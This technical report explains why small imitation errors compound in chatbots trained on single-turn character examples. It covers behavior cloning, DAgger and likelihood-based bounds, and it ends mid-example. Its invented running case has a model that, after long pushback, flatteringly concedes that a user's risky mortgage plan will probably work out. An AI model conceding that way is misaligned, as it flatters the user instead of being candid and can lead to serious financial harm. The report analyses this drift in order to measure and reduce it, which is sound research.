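# Compounding Error and Covariate Shift in Chatbots Trained on Single-Turn Examples of Character

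## What does it mean to teach a chatbot its character by imitation?

A chatbot is a language model trained further to act as a conversational assistant. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency in how the model replies, such as flattering users, being blunt, staying calm under criticism or apologising at length. Developers call shaping these dispositions *character training*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced character training with Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The company regards it as more than a product feature, because a model's dispositions affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations.

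A common way to teach a disposition is by example. Someone writes or edits replies that show it, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like them. The author of such an *authored example* is often another model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethically difficult problem. Claude drafted the user's request and revised it, answered under extra instructions, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rewriting mattered most: without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test runs, against about 1% with it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, among them a calm one and a candid one, and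 had a teacher model answer prompts in character. (Their first training stage also used the untrained model's replies as examples of what to avoid, so it was not pure imitation.)

Many authored examples are *single-turn*: one user message and one reply. Conversations in use are often *multi-turn*, with several of each.

### From a history to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. The *history* is everything in the conversation before the reply, including the model's own earlier replies. The model is therefore a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply for a given history. Such a rule is called a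 *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid h)$, where $h$ is the history, $y$ the reply and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning changes $\theta$ so that the authored replies become more probable. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the history and the earlier tokens of the same reply. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to handle. For $N$ examples, where example $i$ has history $h_i$ and a reply of $T_i$ tokens, training seeks the parameters that maximise

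$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid h_i,\, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1}\right).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole reply has probability 0.09 and log-likelihood −2.41. An update that raises the middle token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the reply's probability to 0.27 and raises its log-likelihood to −1.31. Training consists of thousands of small updates of this kind. Usually only the assistant's words count towards the log-likelihood. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for instance, fine-tuned two models on single-turn dialogues and computed the loss (the quantity that training reduces, here the negative log-likelihood) on the assistant's message alone.

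The earlier tokens $y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1}$ in the formula come from the author. Even where the model would have written something else, training uses the author's tokens as the context for predicting the next one.

### Fine-tuning as imitation learning

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner copies demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes an *expert* that acts in a series of situations, or states, while a recorder stores each state with the action the expert took. *Behavior cloning*, the simplest way to use the recording, treats every state-action pair as a separate training example and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. It ignores the order of the pairs, and so ignores that each action helps determine the next state.

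Supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to behavior cloning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) shows this by treating the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the text with that token added as the next state. With a suitable measure of error at each step, the two methods minimise the same quantity up to a constant.

A whole reply can also serve as the action. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) define the state as the transcript up to the user's latest message. The next state adds the model's reply and the user's next message, which the model can influence but not determine. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same formulation but allows other information to arrive with the user's message. The token-level and reply-level descriptions are compatible, and *ATPO* (2026), a study of medical dialogue, combines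 them by nesting the token choices inside the choice of a reply. The two descriptions differ greatly in the *horizon*, the number of steps in an episode. The table shows how they correspond for a conversation of 50 turns with replies of 200 tokens.

| Imitation learning | A step is a turn | A step is a token |
|---|---|---|
| State | The history, up to the user's latest message | The history plus the part of the reply already written |
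| Action | A whole reply | The next token |
| What produces the next state | The reply and the user's answer to it | The addition of the token |
| Expert | The author of the examples | The author of the examples |
| Policy | The model | The model |
| Horizon | 50 | 10,000 |

Whether we count each token or each turn as a step matters because, in the worst case, a cloned policy's total error grows with the square of the horizon, the number of steps. This report counts turns by default, since a reader can say whether a reply was candid but seldom whether a single token was.

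The analogy with teaching a robot is loose in one respect. An expert teaching a robot normally demonstrates the whole task, so the recording includes late states as well as early ones. Someone who writes single-turn examples demonstrates only the first step of a conversation, so the data doesn't show how they would reply at turn 20, even if they had written the previous 19 replies themselves.

### Dispositions and skills

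Imitation learning in robotics mostly concerns skills such as navigation, and its results may not carry over to character. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Skills are capabilities, while dispositions such as candour and calm are propensities. A skill can often be checked, as when a sum is marked or a program is tested, and it matters only when a task calls for it. Candour and calm have no correct answer to check against, and a chatbot must show them in every reply.

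A disposition can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model success on a task as rising steadily with capability, but rising and then falling with a propensity. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. The even chance is worth the most on average (15 dollars), but an overcautious chooser will take the certain 10 dollars and a reckless one will try for the 500. Candour plausibly works the same way, so a model with too little would evade and one with too much would scold.

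Someone therefore has to read and judge the replies, since asking the model about itself is a poor substitute. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice on realistic dilemmas and found that models that described themselves as unimpulsive often recommended the impulsive course. A second model matched each free-form reply to one of two prepared courses of action, and the researchers agreed with all 100 of the verdicts they checked by hand. Manner is probably harder to rate than the choice of action, because the content of a reply may give no clue to it. When Maiya and colleagues asked several of their personas where to buy steroids, all declined, one sarcastically, one gently and one in metaphors about rivers.

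### An adviser under pressure

Consider a developer who wants a model to say calmly and plainly when a user's plan is flawed. The developer fine-tunes it on 5,000 single-turn examples. In each of them a user describes a plan, and the authored reply names the flaw without hedging or heat. Tests on new plans go well, with only 2 unsatisfactory replies in 100. Then a user writes that she will mortgage her house to open a second café, although her first one loses money. The model points out the problem. She disagrees, and she keeps arguing for 40 turns. (The case and its percentages are invented, to give the terms something to refer to.)

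At turn 1 her message resembles the training data. By turn 2 the history contains a reply from the assistant and an objection to it, and none of the 5,000 examples has a history like that. This difference between the histories in training and those in use is called a *covariate shift*. The best reply may be as plain as it was at the start, since the café still loses money, but the model has had no direct training on such inputs. Even fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations may not remove the problem. As Gao and colleagues point out, the earlier turns in such data usually come from another policy, so a low training error does not guarantee good replies once the model's own turns fill the history.

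Covariate shift does not always cause harm. The advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used also improved Claude's conduct in simulated tasks where the model itself, not a user, faced the dilemma. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, is therefore too strict in claiming as a general rule that an imitator learns the expert's path but not what to do when a situation matches no example. How far a trained disposition extends to unfamiliar histories has to be measured.

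Suppose that at turn 12 the model writes that she knows her business best and that the loan will probably work out. This is a *lapse*, a reply that does not show the trained disposition. An irritable lecture would also have been a lapse. From turn 13 on, the history contains the assistant's concession. If that concession makes further concessions more likely, the result is *compounding error*, in which errors change the history and so make later errors more likely. If the model goes back at turn 13 to saying calmly that the plan is unsound, that is a *recovery*.

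The covariate shift that comes from the model's own text is called *exposure bias*. A text generator trains on text that others supply but has to continue text that it produced itself. Arora and colleagues trace the term to work from 2015 and 2016. Exposure bias is only part of the shift in the café conversation. Even if the author had written the first 11 replies, all of them candid, the history at turn 12 would still be longer and more quarrelsome than anything in the training set. Exposure bias is the further shift that comes from the model writing those replies itself. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) stress that the model gets no practice in correcting its own mistakes, because training resets the text to the author's version after every token. Their position paper is mainly about reasoning errors rather than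 lapses of character, but the point about the training data applies to both.

*Drift* is a rise in the lapse rate as a conversation goes on, or a measured move away from the trained character. A conversation can contain one lapse or many without drift. If the chance of a lapse is 2% at every turn, about 55% of 40-turn conversations will contain at least one, but the model is no worse at the end than at the beginning. If instead each lapse makes another more likely, so that the chance is 2% after a good reply but 95% after a lapse, the lapse rate climbs from 2% at turn 1 to about 27% at turn 40. If the chance after a lapse is only 50%, the rate never reaches 4%. Errors compound in both the 95% and 50% cases, but a user would be likely to notice drift only in the 95% case, where the model rarely recovers from a lapse.

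### Training on the model's own conversations

Authored examples fix the histories in advance. *On-policy* training instead uses histories that the model being trained has produced. For the café adviser, the developer could have the model converse for 40 turns with a *simulated user*, a language model playing the human, and take the history as it stands after the lapse at turn 12. The author then writes the reply that the model should have given at turn 13, and the model trains on that reply. DAgger, an algorithm that collects an expert's corrections in the situations the learner reaches, works on the same idea. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from fixed demonstrations to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, separates two choices that this comparison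 combines, namely where the histories come from and what kind of guidance the model gets on them. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own histories, but it supplies a score instead of the expert's action that DAgger provides. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that a fresh reply from the student model after a replayed teacher history does not make that history the student's own, and that conversations from an earlier version of the student become outdated as training proceeds.

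Whether the developer needs any of this depends on what goes wrong in long conversations. If each lapse makes further lapses more likely, the lapse rate would rise as the conversation continues, and training on corrections to the model's own histories would address the cause. But a persistent user might draw a concession at turn 40 from a model that had made no earlier mistakes, or the length of the conversation might weaken the effect of the training regardless of what the history contains. In either of those cases, training on authored conversations with stubborn users might work just as well, and the developer wouldn't need to collect the model's own mistakes. The developer therefore needs to find out whether a model like the café adviser drifts and, if it does, whether its own errors cause the drift.

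## Why can small imitation errors grow, and how does DAgger limit them?

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are bad. If no reply affected the ones after it, a 50-turn conversation would contain 0.5 bad replies on average. If one bad reply can lead to others, imitation-learning theory puts the worst case at 25. Much of the reasoning behind that figure comes from work on steering vehicles, and none of it is specific to language.

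*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a human player. The program, a simple linear predictor, matched the player's steering well, and did almost as well on recordings held back from training. But when it drove in the game, the car soon left the road, and training on more recordings did not help. Sooner or later the program steered slightly differently from the player, which moved the car away from the middle of the road. The game images then looked unlike most of those in the training data, which made another error more likely.

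An error can also lead more directly to its own repetition. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which a driver who is braking nearly always keeps braking. Because the previous action predicts the next one so well, the car learns to rely on it, and when it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. A chatbot that has learned to stay consistent with its earlier replies could likewise keep conceding after one mistaken concession.

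### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage, which grows with the square of the horizon. Write $T$ for the horizon, and let every step carry a cost between 0 and 1. For a chatbot, a lapse could cost 1 and a reply in character 0. $J(\pi)$ is the average total cost of following a policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the learner. At step $t$ of the expert's own histories, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $e_t$. The average of these probabilities,

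$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t,$$

is the error rate that a developer would measure on held-out demonstrations. The theorem is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e.$$

At about the same time, Syed and Schapire published a similar result with a very short proof in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*.

If the expert and the learner each talk to the same user, who reacts in the same way to the same replies, the two histories are identical until the learner first departs from what the expert would do. The first departure can therefore come at step $t$ only if the learner errs at step $t$ of the expert's history, which has probability $e_t$. The chance that the learner departs at all is at most the sum of these probabilities, $e_1 + \dots + e_T = Te$. One factor of $T$ comes from this sum, because a longer conversation has more steps at which a first mistake can happen.

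Once the learner departs from the expert, it faces histories that the expert never produced, and a low $e$ does not limit its errors there. The proof therefore uses the worst case, in which the learner has a cost of 1 at every remaining step and the expert would have had a cost of 0. There are at most $T$ such steps, so the extra cost is at most $Te \times T = T^2e$.

This count is generous, since a mistake at step $t$ can spoil only the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the limit falls to $eT(T+1)/2$, or about 12.8 lapses for $T=50$ and $e=0.01$. The limit reaches 25 only if the mistakes come at the start. Suppose a model lapses on half of all opening messages but never lapses later when the history is the expert's. Its error rate on the expert's histories is still 1%, because it errs half the time at one turn in 50. If it never recovers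 from a lapse, half of its own conversations contain 50 lapses and the rest contain none, so the average is exactly 25.

Ross and Bagnell also built an example that reaches the limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the learner's cost in this example as $(1-eT)J(\pi^*) + T^2e$. A learner would have this cost if it incurred the maximum cost $T$ with probability $eT$ and otherwise did as well as the expert.

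The bound $T^2e$ is only useful when $e$ is below $1/T$, because a conversation of $T$ turns can't contain more than $T$ lapses. At an error rate of 1%, it stops being useful at 100 turns. If we counted tokens instead of turns, a conversation of 10,000 tokens would need an error rate below one in 10,000 for the bound to be useful.

Behavior cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after a single demonstration, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, so the example does not show that behavior cloning must do this badly. The theorem converts an error rate into a cost, but it does not give the error rate that a given amount of data will produce. Rajaraman and colleagues instead bound the cost using the number of demonstrations. With $N$ demonstrations, $|S|$ possible situations and an expert who always acts the same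 way in the same situation, behavior cloning's extra cost is at most of the order of $|S|T^2/N$. This bound still grows with the square of the horizon, although under other assumptions behavior cloning avoids that growth.

### Lapses and recoveries

The proof counts every mistake as permanent. To see how much depends on this, take again a chatbot whose chance of a lapse depends only on whether its last reply was one. In this two-state model, whose numbers are made up, the reply after one in character is a lapse with probability $e = 0.01$. After a lapse, the next reply is back in character with probability $r$. The chatbot starts in character, so if $p_t$ is the chance that reply $t$ is a lapse, then $p_0 = 0$ and

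$$p_t = (1-p_{t-1})\,e + p_{t-1}(1-r).$$

The solution is

$$p_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\left(1-(1-e-r)^t\right).$$

As the conversation goes on, the second factor approaches 1 and the share of lapsed replies settles at $e/(e+r)$, where new lapses and recoveries balance. Adding up $p_1, p_2, \dots$ gives the expected number of lapsed replies.

| Chance of recovery at each turn, $r$ | Long-run share of lapsed replies | Lapsed replies in 50 turns | Lapsed replies in 100 turns |
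|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 5.8 | 14.1 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9.4 | 28.7 |
| 0 | 100% | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| Limit from $T^2e$ | – | 25 | 100 |

With $r = 0.99$, a lapse is no more likely after a lapse than after a good reply, so errors do not compound. With $r=0.5$ they compound a little, but doubling the conversation's length still only about doubles the number of lapses. With $r=0$, doubling the length multiplies the lapses by 3.4. The total is still well below the bound, because the bound allows for all of the mistakes to begin at the first turn, while this chatbot's mistakes can begin at any turn.

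The row for $r=0.01$ corresponds to a known example, a game adapted from Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*. In each round, a player sees a picture and presses one of two buttons. One picture means that the correct button is the same as in the previous round, and another means that it has switched. If a learner relies only on its own last press, a single slip makes it wrong in every later round until it slips again, even though it follows the rule correctly. Its chance of recovering in any round is therefore the same as its chance of slipping. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in this kind of problem, which also gives 9.4 for 50 rounds and a 1% error rate.

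A lapse in this model lasts $1/r$ turns on average, which is two turns for $r=0.5$ and 20 turns for $r=0.05$. Whether errors compound seriously depends on this length. But a developer who tests the chatbot on the expert's histories would measure the same 1% in every row of the table, because those histories contain no lapses and so $r$ doesn't affect the result.

For the same reason, examples without lapses never teach a model to recover from one. Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert's laps were all much alike, and a program that learned from them fell off the track just as often after training on more laps. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program that imitated it often got stuck against an obstacle, where the expert had never been.

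A language model may do better than these programs, which were linear predictors trained from scratch, because it has already been trained on many passages in which people correct themselves or take back a concession. Its recovery rate $r$ could be high even if no authored example shows a recovery. But the training data for the disposition doesn't guarantee this, so $r$ has to be measured.

### How DAgger works

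Ross and Bagnell proposed forward training, a simple way to train on an expert's corrections that uses a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's opening actions. The developer then lets this policy take step 1, asks the expert to act at step 2, and trains a second policy on the expert's answers. Each later policy learns the same way, from situations the earlier policies produced. Bagnell notes that if an early policy errs, the later ones can learn how the expert recovers. But a task with 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies, and the task cannot run to the end until the last policy is ready.

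DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains one policy for all the steps. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011. The algorithm has six steps.

1. Record the expert performing the task, and store every situation together with the expert's action.
2. Train a policy on the stored pairs.
3. Run the task again under shared control. In round $i$, the expert chooses each action with probability $\beta_i$ and the current policy chooses it otherwise.
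4. For every situation that comes up, ask the expert for the right action and store the pair, even if the policy was in control and did something else.
5. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a falling $\beta_i$. At the end, keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

The expert does not have to share control with the policy. Early policies make many mistakes and can spend time in situations that a better policy would never reach, so some help from the expert can make the data more useful. In the Mario game, when the expert's share of control was halved each round, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 in stages about 4,250 long. He travelled almost as far, 2,980, when the expert gave up control after the first round. Reducing the expert's share by only a tenth each round slowed learning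 considerably. The theory requires only that the average of the expert's shares $\beta_i$ goes to zero, since the aim is a policy that works without help.

Keeping the data from earlier rounds also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest round could learn to escape from an obstacle but forget how to run along clear ground.

In the racing game, each round consisted of one lap with about 1,000 situations. The DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. By Bagnell's account, a policy trained by ordinary imitation on the same amount of data fell off three or four times per lap. The gain was smaller in a third experiment, in which a program read handwritten words letter by letter and used its guess at each letter to help identify the next. The program identified 83.6% of letters correctly with ordinary imitation and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross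 and colleagues note that the previous guess was only a small part of the program's input. Most of the input was the image of the letter, which an earlier mistake could not change.

### Why one of the policies must do well

It isn't obvious that DAgger should stabilize, because each new policy reaches new situations that the previous round's corrections may not cover. Ross and colleagues address this by treating the rounds as a problem in *online learning*, in which a learner commits to a choice, finds out how well it did, and chooses again.

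In round $i$ the developer commits to the policy $\hat\pi_i$. The round then produces a set of situations with the expert's answers. For any policy $\pi$, let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be its loss on that set, meaning how far it disagrees with the expert. After $N$ rounds we can look back and ask which single policy would have had the lowest average loss over all the rounds. *Regret* is the gap between the learner's average loss and that policy's. An online learning method has no regret if the gap shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. In symbols,

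$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

In each round, DAgger picks the policy that best fits all the data so far. Online-learning researchers call this "follow the leader", and it has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that curve upwards everywhere.

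If the expert takes no part in control, the situations in round $i$ come from $\hat\pi_i$ itself, so $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ measures that policy's loss on its own histories, which ordinary imitation leaves unchecked. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the minimum on the right-hand side, the average loss of the best single policy on all the collected data. The average of the policies' losses on their own histories is then at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. At least one policy does no worse than this average, so its loss on the histories it produces is also at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$.

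If the expert shares control, the situations differ somewhat from those the policy would reach alone. Ross and colleagues show that the difference between the two distributions is at most $2T\beta_i$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\beta_i$ is the expert's share of control in round $i$. For 50 steps and a share that halves each round, the bound is about 0.006 by round 15.

DAgger's guarantee does not ensure that the last policy is a good one, so the algorithm ends with a validation test, although Bagnell reports that the last policy usually suffices in practice. A more serious limit is that $\epsilon_N$ may be large. If no single policy of the available kind can match the expert both in ordinary situations and after mistakes, DAgger cannot produce one. The formal results also cover simpler learners, such as linear predictors, and do not extend to large neural networks, including language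 models, whose losses are not strongly convex. Bagnell found in practice, though without a proof, that DAgger is effective well outside those conditions.

### What one wrong action can cost

A low error rate on the learner's own histories limits the total cost, but the limit also depends on how much harm each error does. Ross and colleagues measure this harm with a number $u$. For any situation the learner reaches, they compare the total cost if the expert acts from that point to the end with the total cost if the learner takes one wrong action and then the expert takes over. $u$ is the largest possible difference between the two.

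Suppose the learner acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert for the rest, and let $J_k$ be the average cost. $J_0$ is the cost of the expert alone and $J_T$ is the cost of the learner alone. Going from $J_{k-1}$ to $J_k$ changes who acts at step $k$ and nothing else. The change matters only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and then it costs at most $u$. If $e_{\text{own}}$ is the learner's average error rate on its own histories, adding up the $T$ changes gives

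$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\,e_{\text{own}}.$$

DAgger guarantees that at least one of its policies has a cost above the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. This takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ if each round supplies unlimited data. With only a few runs per round, the proven requirement rises to the order of $u^2T^2$. These requirements are very cautious, since 15 rounds were enough for a racing lap of about 1,000 steps.

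If the cost is the number of lapses, then $u=1$, because an expert who takes over after a lapse would reply in character straight away. The bound is then the number of turns times the lapse rate, and DAgger helps only by keeping that rate low. In the two-state model with $r=0.05$, the chatbot errs on 1% of the expert's histories but on nearly 12% of its own. If corrections also reduced the chance of a lapse following another lapse to 1%, the expected number of lapses in 50 turns would fall from 5.8 to 0.5.

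But $u$ can be much larger when the cost includes consequences. If the café adviser concedes at turn 12 and the owner signs the loan at once, an expert who takes over at turn 13 can't undo it, however candid they are. If every later turn counts as costly because she is now in debt, $u$ is close to the number of turns left. When $u$ is as large as $T$, DAgger's guaranteed bound grows with $T^2$, as it does for behavior cloning.

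This reconciles the case for DAgger with a result from Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that no algorithm can guarantee an extra loss below the order of $|S|T^2/N$ on every task, even if it can query the expert during training. In their worst cases, the learner meets situations it has no information about, and its mistakes there keep adding to the loss until the end of the task. Corrections are worth collecting when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. An expert can usually restore candour and calm after a lapse, if what counts is the reply itself.

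### What the results assume

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in any situation the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many robotics settings, because a person has to supply quick steering commands while the car responds to someone else's. Writing replies for a chatbot is easier, since the conversation doesn't change while the writer reads it, but the right reply may be less clear. After the model has told the café owner that her loan will probably work out, a candid writer could openly withdraw the remark or simply return to the facts, and the original examples don't show which is better.

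If nobody can query the expert, the demonstrations would have to include conversation histories that contain lapses. Spencer and colleagues assume that the learner reaches each situation at most $C$ times as often as the expert does. The extra cost of behavior cloning is then at most the smaller of $TCue$ and $T^2e$. With $T=50$, $u=1$, $e=0.01$ and $C=20$, the bound is 10 lapses instead of 25. If the expert never lapses, no finite $C$ exists and only the quadratic bound applies.

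The theorems also assume that the penalty for each step lies between 0 and 1, but DAgger ignores differences within that range. A slightly curt sentence and a reckless endorsement of the mortgage would both count as one disagreement with the author. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) addresses this with a method that accounts for each action's penalty. The method needs estimates of those penalties, which are hard to obtain for something like tone.

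Ross and Bagnell's proof also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which human authors don't. Without this assumption, Syed and Schapire's bound is $2T^2\sqrt{e}$, which is 20 times as large as $T^2e$ when $e=0.01$. Judging only whether a reply is in character, and ignoring its exact words, would avoid most of the problem.

The proofs treat the horizon $T$ as fixed and known, but a user decides when to stop, and the model's replies affect that decision. For example, a user might end an argument sooner if the model concedes than if it is candid. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep having effects. In the two-state model with $r=0.05$, this is about 20 turns, even in a 500-turn conversation.

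The error rate $e$ is an average over whole conversations conducted by the expert. A developer who has only single-turn examples can estimate only $e_1$, the error rate on opening messages, and so cannot calculate the quadratic bound.

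## Does the quadratic result hold for language models?

The bound $T^2e$ takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, started from the amount of data instead. They found that behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic growth when trained with the log loss, the negative log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning also minimises. The two main conditions are that the total payoff of an episode lies between 0 and a fixed number $R$, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. The demonstrations must also be complete episodes, which single-turn examples are not.

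### A bound that does not grow with length

The result uses the *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $P(o)$ be the probability of a whole conversation $o$ when the expert writes the replies, and $Q(o)$ its probability when the model does, with the same user in both cases. The squared distance is

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_o \left(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2.$$

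The squared Hellinger distance is 0 if the model produces each conversation as often as the expert does, and 2 if they never produce the same one. Suppose we record only whether each conversation stays in character, and 98% of the expert's conversations do, compared with 90% of the model's. The squared distance between these two distributions is about 0.032, so the distance is about 0.18.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, $|\Pi|$ the number of models in it, and $n$ the number of expert conversations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model satisfies

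$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof uses the average of $\sqrt{Q(o)/P(o)}$ over the expert's conversations, which is $1 - D^2/2$. The product of these square roots over $n$ independent conversations averages $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $\exp(-nD^2/2)$. Training picks the candidate that makes the data most probable. Since the expert is one of the candidates, another can be picked only if its product is at least 1, and the chance of that is no larger than the product's average. So the chance that training picks any candidate at distance $D$ or more is at most $|\Pi|\exp(-nD^2/2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $D^2$ gives the bound.

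The number of turns never enters. Because log-likelihoods add up over tokens, training on tokens already compares the candidates on whole conversations. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so for real models a measure of how many of them behave noticeably differently has to replace $|\Pi|$.)

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a reader gives each whole conversation a score from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most $D$ below the expert's. With a million candidate models, 5,000 conversations and $\delta = 0.05$, $D^2$ is at most 0.0067, so the model's average score is at most 0.082 below the expert's, whether the conversations last 5 turns or 500.

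If we count lapses instead, a 50-turn conversation can contain up to 50, so $R = 50$. For an expert who always gives the same reply to the same history, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $4RD^2$, or 1.3 lapses with the numbers above. At 100 turns the limit is 2.7. Doubling the length doubles this limit, whereas it would quadruple $T^2e$.

Both bounds are correct, but the quadratic one combines two worst cases that can't occur together. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a conversation. The extra cost is at most $R\rho$. The quadratic argument replaces $\rho$ with its largest possible value, $Te$, which it reaches only if every error falls in a different conversation. But training on $n$ conversations limits $\rho$ itself. If $\rho$ equals $Te$, then $e$ is only $\rho/T$. If $e$ is as large as $\rho$, the errors are concentrated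 in a few conversations and $\rho$ is far below $Te$. The earlier example model, which lapsed on half of all opening messages, reached the limit of 25 lapses with an error rate of only 1%, but a few dozen expert conversations would give training ample evidence against it.

The argument depends on the model using the same parameters at every turn. If each turn had its own parameters, as in the worst cases of Rajaraman and colleagues, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$ and the quadratic growth would return. A language model's case is more favourable because it uses one set of parameters throughout.

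### Experts who vary

The guarantee is weaker for human authors, because they don't always reply in the same way. Suppose an author is blunt throughout half of the conversations and gentle throughout the other half. To match the average number of blunt replies per conversation of $T$ turns to within about one, the model has to estimate the share of blunt conversations to within $1/T$, which takes on the order of $T^2$ conversations. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even if it can query the expert during training. This loss doesn't come from errors that lead to further errors, and it disappears if both manners count as being in character. Foster and colleagues also show that the number of conversations needed grows only in proportion to $T$ if no single action can change the later payoff much.

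DAgger also has less of an advantage under these assumptions. On some tasks, no method can bring the loss below the order of $T/n$, even if it can query the expert and the expert can recover from any mistake at once. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction with the expert to help in practice. In one example they construct, the expert's first action varies in a complicated way, but the right second action is simple. An imitator working from recordings has to learn the complicated first action, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn to correct it. Character training could resemble this example if an author's openings are hard to copy but the right response to a lapse is easy to describe.

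Their experiments support the theory in part. A simulated walking robot and a program that played an Atari game learned from recordings of between 50 and 500 steps. With the total payoff on a fixed scale, the imitators did no worse on long tasks than on short ones, and in the game they did slightly better. The third test was closer to language. A small GPT-2-style transformer, the expert, had to close a series of nested brackets in the right order, and a second transformer with the same design learned from its output. The loss increased with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings of brackets require a more complex model, and they found that the expert's weights grew with length. This evidence is indirect, but it illustrates a limit of the theorem, in which length drops out of the formula only if longer conversations are no harder to imitate.

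### When no available model matches the expert

A small model trained on a stronger model's replies may be unable to reproduce them exactly, whatever its parameters. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that error can then grow with the length of the text, even with unlimited training data. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the stronger model and the best possible version of the small one. On some tasks, next-token training produces a model whose squared distance is of the order of $\varepsilon^2T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, up to a maximum of order 1. If $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and the text has 1,000 tokens, the best version would lose at most 0.032 points of quality, the square root of 0.001. But $0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$, so the trained model can be wrong in a large share of its texts.

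An example from their proofs, with numbers filled in, shows how this happens. Every reply is 1,000 tokens long, and each token is either *a* or *b*. The expert answers ordinary prompts with all *a*s and rare prompts, which are one in 1,000, with all *b*s. Training can produce either of two models. Model A answers every ordinary prompt perfectly, but after a rare prompt it picks each token at random with equal odds. Model B answers the rare prompts perfectly, but on 69% of all prompts it has a one-in-five chance of getting the first token wrong.

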